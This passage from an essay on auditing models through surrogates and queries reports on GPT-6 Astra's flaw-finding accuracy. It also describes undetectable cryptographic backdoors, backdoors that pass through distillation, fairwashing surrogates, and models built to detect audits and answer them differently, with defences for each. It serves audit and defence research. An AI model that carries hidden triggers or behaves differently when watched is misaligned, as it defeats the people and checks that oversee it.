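GPT-6 Astra was run three times on each model. It could run its own code and query the model but could not see the weights or the patients' records. The prompt described the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws. A program judged the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run.

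The surrogates reached a mean R-squared of 0.976 on the log-odds and were least faithful to the neural networks, at 0.941. Surrogates fitted by ordinary regression reached a mean of 0.959. To judge whether GPT-6 Astra had found a flaw, Liu and Yang used its list of problems, not the surrogate. The results therefore don't show how many of the flaws a person would notice by reading the surrogates, which had a median of 128 terms.

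Three of the 72 runs missed the planted flaw, all on the model with the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so a fairer count is 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list.

Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. They admit that the comparison was unfair, because they knew which kinds of flaw to look for, gave the script a list of established risk factors, and had it measure problems the same way the check did. Still, an auditor who already knows what to look for may not need a language model.

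### Why did so many reports fail the check?

Liu and Yang checked each reported problem on the model itself. A step or a subgroup passed if its average effect was at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale, which would turn a 50% risk into 56%. A reversed risk factor passed if its average effect went the wrong way. They had expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 60% did. They then sorted the failures by cause:

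| Reported problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Real but too small | True only for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step in risk | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Effect in the wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup with the wrong risk | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were steps that were real but too small, with a median size of 0.15. They all came from the boosted trees and the boosting machines, whose predictions move in steps by design. GPT-6 Astra had described these models correctly but reported features that hardly mattered.

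Overall, 15% of the reports described something not found in the model. The rate was 9% for steps, which made up most of the reports, 33% for subgroups, and 55% for effects in the wrong direction. The overall figure is therefore misleadingly low for some purposes, such as auditing for unfair treatment, where subgroups matter most.

GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on the clean models. The first problem on the list passed the check in 6 runs and was not in the model at all in 11. So although a planted flaw usually came first when there was one, a problem at the top of the list was not good evidence of a serious flaw.

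An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), reported far fewer false alarms on networks trained on simulated patients. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it raised none in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Part of the difference is probably that the study counted only effects of at least 0.5 as false alarms. GPT-6 Astra also listed three to eight smaller irregularities in each of those runs, which did not count. The same list could look excellent or poor depending on the threshold, so the auditor should set the threshold before seeing the list.

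### Did access to the weights help?

Access to the weights made little difference in either study. For the two clean neural networks in the stroke audit, it raised the mean R-squared from 0.947 to 0.951. In the simulated study, the researchers trained a network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three with queries alone. Outside auditors may therefore not need the weights, at least for small models with a few dozen inputs that they can query freely.

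Liu and Yang state several limits of the stroke audit. It used one language model and one data set, and GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included published results from the trial. The flaws were large and artificial. The researchers chose the categories for failed reports after seeing the results, and the "too small" category has no lower bound. They also kept their plan in a private repository instead of a public registry. I think the most important limit is that the prompt named the three kinds of flaw. Someone auditing a real model has no such list, and the study doesn't show how many flaws GPT-6 Astra would have found without one.

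### Three separate claims

An audit report can make three claims about a flaw, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The surrogate penalises Northside | The surrogate's curves or predictions |
| The lender's model penalises Northside | A paired test on the lender's model |
| The penalty matters in the world | Real defaults, the number of people it affects, and a legal or moral standard |

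*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how business researchers turn statements about a model's predictions into statements about real outcomes. An accurate sentence such as "the model predicts more defaults in Northside" can easily become "people in Northside default more", which the model alone cannot establish.

A better surrogate would not close this gap. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfect description of a model that predicts perfectly describes only the model. The model may reach the right answers through correlations unrelated to the real causes. To learn about those causes, a researcher needs outside evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment.

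Liu and Yang tested this on their clean models. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in them that were not established medical knowledge. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. Liu and Yang then kept only the relationships that also held in the data the models had trained on. The share that held in later patients still depended heavily on where the candidates came from:

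| Source of the relationships | Passed the check on the training data | Held in later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of inputs | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| GPT-6 Astra's list | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| A simple regression search | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Established risk factors | 17 | 17 (100%) |

All four sources faced the same check, but passing it was much stronger evidence of a flaw for some than for others, as in the example with 1,000 candidates.

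If a model's predicted risk jumps at a certain age, the jump might not be a mistake, because patients' real risk may jump at that age too. An auditor therefore needs data on real outcomes to show that a model is inaccurate. She may not need that data to show that the model is unfair, because a lender can be wrong to use a postcode even if it predicts default correctly.

She should also estimate how many people the flaw affects. If 5,000 people from Northside apply each year and her 400 applicants are typical of them, a penalty of 5.5 points means about 275 extra refusals a year, provided the lender follows the model's decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to estimate harm to patients from their results for a similar reason, since a hospital may have other safeguards between the model and the patient.

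### When the original can be run only on existing records

Sometimes the auditor cannot submit altered applications. The owner may release only old records with their scores, as in the COMPAS audits, or agree to run the model only on real cases, so she cannot change one feature and hold the rest fixed. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026), which studies whether models leak their training data, describes the same change as a move from a randomised experiment to an observational study. The main danger in an observational study is confounding, where the groups she compares may differ in other ways that affect the result.

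She should split the records before looking at them, then use one part to fit the surrogate and the other to test the flaws it suggests. In the test part, she can look for pairs of applicants, one from Northside and one from elsewhere, with nearly the same income, debts and credit history. If the lender declines the Northside applicant more often, this supports the suspicion. But she can only match people on features in the records. The missing-feature test that Tan and colleagues used on COMPAS can sometimes reveal that an important input is absent.

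She can also calculate how strong a hidden feature would have to be to explain the result. Suppose the lender's approval rate is 6 percentage points lower for Northside applicants than for matched applicants elsewhere. If a gap in employment lowers the approval rate by 20 points, then to explain the whole difference, such gaps would have to be 30 points more common among the Northside applicants, because $0.30\times20=6$. If employment records show a difference of 5 points, employment gaps explain only 1 of the 6 points, though another hidden feature could explain the rest.

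Some flaws can be confirmed without altering inputs. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) tests whether a model performs worse for particular groups, using only its predictions and the real outcomes for people outside its training data. Using COMPAS records for 6,781 people, Cherian and Candès tested 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%. This method can confirm that COMPAS makes more mistakes about a group, but it can't show which input causes them.

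The surrogate's form matters more for claims about a particular input when the auditor has only records. Rudin and colleagues showed this when they questioned ProPublica's finding on race by changing the assumed effect of age. The auditor should refit her analysis with several reasonable forms and report whether the flaw appears in all of them. If it doesn't, or if the records contain no comparable people, she should call the flaw unconfirmed.

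She can also ask the owner to run the paired test and publish the results. Cen and Alur point out that the owner has little reason to agree if its model is presumed to comply. They suggest that a regulator could reverse the presumption and require the owner to provide enough evidence that the model meets the standard.

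## Which flaws does a surrogate miss, and can a model's owner hide them?

A surrogate can only learn from the answers the original model gives the auditor, so it tends to miss failures that the auditor's queries never trigger, including those hidden on purpose. An owner who recognises an audit can also give the auditor different answers from the ones customers would get.

### How many queries does it take to meet a rare failure?

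Suppose the original fails on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ random queries include at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$, so to have a 95% chance she needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 inputs, about 30,000 random queries give a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. At the price Liu and colleagues gave for GPT-4o, those queries would cost about $60. Noticing one bad answer among 30,000 is harder than paying for them. The failure may still matter, since it would occur about 100 times a year at a lender that scores a million applications annually.

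A surrogate trained without any examples of a failure is unlikely to reproduce it, and one example in 30,000 would probably not change the surrogate much. High fidelity doesn't rule out this problem, because a surrogate that missed every such failure could still agree with the original on 99.99% of inputs.

A surrogate can still show a rare failure if it follows from the model's common behaviour. If the lender's model increasingly overstates risk with age, a surrogate fitted mostly to younger people may continue the trend and show the problem at age 90. Conmy's Llama student similarly picked up denials about Chinese politics from training data on other subjects.

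Finding a failure takes fewer queries when the auditor samples where failures are likely instead of at random. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and all the failures fall in one unusual group that makes up 1 in 1,000 applicants, the failure rate within that group is 1 in 10, and 29 random queries from it have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the auditor has to suspect that group first.

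### Triggers that no number of queries would reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company secretly keeps a way to change any decision by slightly changing the application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell loan approvals.

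They prove that the company can make this backdoor undetectable to anyone who can only query the classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In outline, the classifier behaves normally unless one part of the application is a valid signature for the rest. Finding such an application without the key is as hard as forging a signature. If a signature had 128 bits and only one was valid for each application, a random guess would succeed about once in $3\times10^{38}$ attempts.

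The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, no efficient method can find even one input on which the tampered classifier and the clean one differ.

This applies to every kind of surrogate. Suppose the auditor builds one surrogate from the tampered classifier and another from the clean one, using the same procedure and the same random choices. Unless a query contains a valid signature, the two classifiers give the same answers, so the surrogates are identical. Cleverer queries or a more flexible surrogate wouldn't help, because any surrogate that revealed the backdoor would provide a way to tell the two classifiers apart, which the theorem rules out. Finding no backdoor in a surrogate is therefore no evidence that the original model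 lacks one of this kind.

Training the surrogate on examples of altered applications would not help much either, because in this construction someone who has seen such applications still cannot produce a new one. A whistleblower's example would let the auditor confirm the backdoor in the original, but a surrogate trained on that example could not predict which other applications trigger the backdoor.

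Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors for two simple types of network that, under stronger assumptions, someone with the weights and the training data cannot detect. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data lack this kind of protection. That is a reason to give auditors the weights, although Liu and Yang found that the weights helped little with ordinary flaws.

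These theorems are about flaws that a malicious builder hides with cryptography, not honest mistakes. The bank can also partly defend itself by adding random noise to each application before scoring it, which disrupts the trigger if the noise is large compared with the company's alteration. An outside auditor can't do this herself, but she can ask whether the bank does.

### Hidden behaviours that distillation passes on, loses or creates

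The backdoors in distillation experiments are usually cruder than these, and whether they reach the student depends on the training signal, the prompts and the backdoor's design. The planted refusal that Mansurov and colleagues studied passed much better through the teacher's probabilities than through its text. But when students matched those probabilities on lists of numbers instead of ordinary instructions, they refused at most 9% of triggered prompts. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors did not pass reliably from teacher to student, but that backdoors designed to survive distillation worked on students up to about 60% of the time.

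A backdoor can also change on the way. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a short meaningless string. For some teachers the string appeared anywhere in the request, and for others only at the end. A small share of the students' training prompts contained it as well. They then tested the trigger and six other meaningless strings. The last column gives the difference between the two refusal rates, in percentage points, for students that had the same prompts but no teacher:

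| Models and position of the trigger | Teacher refuses: trigger | Teacher refuses: other strings | Student refuses: trigger | Student refuses: other strings | Difference without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, anywhere | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen, at the end | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% | 1.3 |
| Llama, anywhere | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 3.0 |
| Llama, at the end | 100% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% | 88.6 |
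| Gemma, anywhere | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 9.8 |
| Gemma, at the end | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% | 77.1 |

In the first row, the backdoor disappeared. The student refused requests with the trigger no more often than requests with the other strings, but it refused 12% of requests with no string, compared with 2% for the teacher. An auditor would have found a slightly uncooperative model and no sign of a trigger. In the fourth row, the backdoor became much more specific in the student, so the auditor would have found the trigger but underestimated how many other strings set off the teacher's backdoor.

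The last column shows that Llama and Gemma students could learn a trigger at the end of the prompt almost entirely from the tampered examples, without a teacher. Where students responded to the trigger also matched the training data. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end responded to it anywhere, but their students responded only at the end. Sumit and colleagues therefore recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions, and including a student trained without the teacher.

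All of these students trained on prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor whose prompts contained it might find the backdoor just by reading the original model's answers, since the same refusal would keep appearing. A surrogate would be more useful if it revealed a trigger she had never sent, but judging by the results of Mansurov and colleagues, a surrogate trained only on text probably would not do so.

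A student can acquire a backdoor that its teacher lacks. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, produced one by tampering with the distillation images while the teacher stayed clean. An auditor who collects queries from public sources could therefore get a false alarm, but she would discover the error when she tried the trigger on the original model.

Safety tests that measure only ordinary refusals can make a student model seem safer when it has inherited a backdoor from its teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a student that learned from a backdoored teacher to behave harmfully when a trigger was present, while becoming better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger.

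### Surrogates chosen to look fair

An owner can build a surrogate too, and publish it as an explanation of the model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a dishonest owner could pick one that looks fairer than the original. Their method searches through lists of if-then rules for ones that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement}+\beta\times\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

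where $K$ is the number of rules, $\lambda$ penalises long lists, and $\beta$ sets how much fairness counts against fidelity. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. From the results, they kept the lists with at most half of the original's unfairness and chose the most faithful.

For a model that predicts income from census data, the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points in the original and 5.8 in the chosen surrogate, which agreed with the original on 90.8% of people. For a model that predicts reoffending, trained on ProPublica's data, the gap between racial groups was 17 points in the original and 8 in the surrogate, and the two agreed on 74.8% of people. The first surrogate could probably convince an auditor, but the second might not, because it disagrees with the original on about one person in four.

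A surrogate can hide so much of a gap between groups because the gap depends on few decisions. If the smaller group makes up a share $s$ of the people, a surrogate can reduce the gap by $\Delta$ while disagreeing with the model on as little as $s\Delta$ of them. About a third of the people in the income data are women, so removing 7.2 points could require disagreement on only 2.4% of people, compared with the 9.2% on which the surrogate disagreed.

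Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. Aïvodji and colleagues considered 2,634 rejected women in the income data. For each one, they found a surrogate that gave the same decision as the original model and showed no unfairness among similar people.

In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tried four data sets and several kinds of original model. They always found a surrogate less than half as unfair as the original, with fidelity above 96% for bank marketing, 92% for income, 90% for credit default and 81% for reoffending. These surrogates were about as faithful on people the owner had not used to choose them, so checking fidelity on new people would not expose the trick.

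Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. If the range is wide, low unfairness in the owner's surrogate is weak evidence that the original model is fair, because the owner could have chosen that surrogate for its low unfairness. An auditor who can query the original doesn't need this calculation, since she can compare its approval rates for the two groups directly.

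### Models that behave well under examination

Querying the original directly is safer than relying on the owner's surrogate, but only if the original processes the auditor's inputs the same way as everyone else's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender. The altered cases that LIME and SHAP rely on often don't resemble real data, so the biased models detected them and used a harmless feature to answer them instead.

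This table shows how often the explanations then ranked a harmless feature above race or gender. The last column shows how often the models built to fool SHAP still gave the original biased decision on real cases:

| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Biased decisions kept when fooling SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

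The models built to fool LIME kept all of their biased decisions. Those built to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real cases as tests and made unbiased decisions on them.

The same trick could fool a surrogate fitted to invented applicants, because a lender could recognise applications that break basic rules, as most of Burger's invented census records did. In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, a surrogate fitted only to altered cases would have pointed to the harmless feature and predicted the real decisions badly. The auditor should therefore check the surrogate against the original's decisions on real people. For a paired test on Northside, she should choose replacement postcodes that fit the rest of the form.

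An owner may not need to examine the inputs to recognise an audit if the regulator announces it or uses a known account. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public advertisement library for scams. According to Reuters, Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found, which made the regulators' search results look clean without fixing the scam problem more generally.

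An owner can hide a gap by changing very few answers. Godinot and colleagues show that removing a gap of $\Delta$ requires at least $\Delta\times n_{\min}$ changes, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 400 queries split equally between two groups, an owner can hide one percentage point by changing two answers. In the earlier test of 400 pairs (800 answers), the lender could have hidden the whole 5.5-point penalty by approving 22 more Northside applications. A surrogate trained on the resulting answers would also look fair.

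### Catching altered answers

One defence is for the auditor to compare the owner's answers with her own labelled data, because an owner who changes decisions to close a gap usually makes some of them less accurate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this defence fails if the owner knows what the auditor expects, because the owner can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. The auditor should therefore use private data rather than a public data set.

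Private data helps the auditor, but often not enough. In simulations, owners could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues gave the auditor up to 5,000 labelled examples, the gap an owner could hide fell to zero in only one of the four cases they plotted, recognising whether a celebrity is smiling. Good models make few errors on such an easy task, so altered answers stand out. Loan default is much harder to predict, so a dishonest lender could probably hide a larger gap.

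An auditor can also send the same applications through ordinary customers' accounts, if the law allows it, and compare the answers. If the lender altered 22 of 800 answers, checking 108 at random would give her a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. If the model's answers vary from run to run, she would have to allow for mismatches that occur without tampering. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested several ways of altering answers and found that detection depended on the method. Detection succeeded in 80% of cases when the owner spread the changes at random across the protected group.

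Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit's questions from the owner. The owner first answers a large set of candidate questions and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of the answers through a cryptographic protocol that doesn't reveal which ones she took. To be confident of passing, the owner has to correct the whole candidate set and leave a margin for chance. The more answers the owner changes, the greater the risk of changing one that the auditor can check against another source. In their calculations on credit, COMPAS and hate-speech data, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of catching the owner.

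The benefit depends partly on how cautious the owner is. An owner willing to fail about half the time needs no margin, so must change about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit. Small groups also remain a problem. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, the chance of detection stayed very low even when the auditor could check 50 answers.

### Restrictions on copying a model

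Copying a commercial model and auditing it with a surrogate both require many of its answers, so measures against copying can also stop audits. According to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit the use of their outputs to train competing models. A readable summary of how a language model scores job applicants hardly competes with that model, but a chat model trained on its answers might, even if the auditor never releases it. Few researchers would want to risk a lawsuit over whether it does.

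The companies have serious reasons for these rules. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, note that Google and Anthropic reported a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation in February 2026, and that such distillation raises legal, intellectual-property and national-security concerns. A copy may also lack the original's safeguards, as Jahan and Sun found with a medical model. These reasons apply much less to a surrogate that an auditor keeps private and deletes afterwards.

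Companies can also withhold material that a surrogate would learn from. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it chose not to show users the raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning may not harm a surrogate much, because Ramesh and colleagues found that student models did not always reproduce their teachers' reasoning. It matters more if the flaw is in the reasoning, for example if a model rejects an applicant because of her postcode but gives another explanation.

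Altering the outputs is a bigger problem for an audit. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution* lists defences that monitor streams of queries, and others that change how a model samples its text or presents its reasoning so that student models learn less from it. If a company alters outputs for everyone, the surrogate will be worse, but a paired test on the original still measures what customers receive. If it alters them only for accounts it suspects of copying the model, an auditor who sends 30,000 systematic queries may be studying outputs that ordinary customers never get.

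Owners can also test whether someone else's model is a copy. The method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution* compares grammatical patterns, using only text. The researchers tried it on twelve public models that others had developed further from distilled copies of DeepSeek-R1. The method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on each of four sets of prompts.

Chen and Du instead trained 50 models on a teacher's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. Their test caught every distilled suspect and flagged none of the independent ones. It assumes that the owner knows some of the questions the suspect was trained on, and that the suspect was trained in a similar way to the comparison models.

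Such tests need access to the suspect model, so they cannot detect a surrogate that stays on the auditor's computer. But if she publishes it so that others can check her work, the owner may be able to show that she broke its terms. She could also use Chen and Du's design to check that her surrogate shares more with the original than an independently trained model would.

Researchers have complained for years that such terms put them at risk. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of account suspensions and lawsuits discourages independent safety research. They proposed a safe harbour, in which AI companies would commit not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. This commitment would help surrogate audits only if it covered training on a model's outputs, and it would not guarantee that auditors get the same outputs as customers.

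Godinot and colleagues offer a compromise for audits that a regulator can impose. Their protocol gives the auditor no more answers than an ordinary audit would, which limits what she could copy. A few hundred answers are far too few to imitate a whole language model, but they could be enough for a narrow surrogate, such as those that estimated a single bias in *Audit Me If You Can*.
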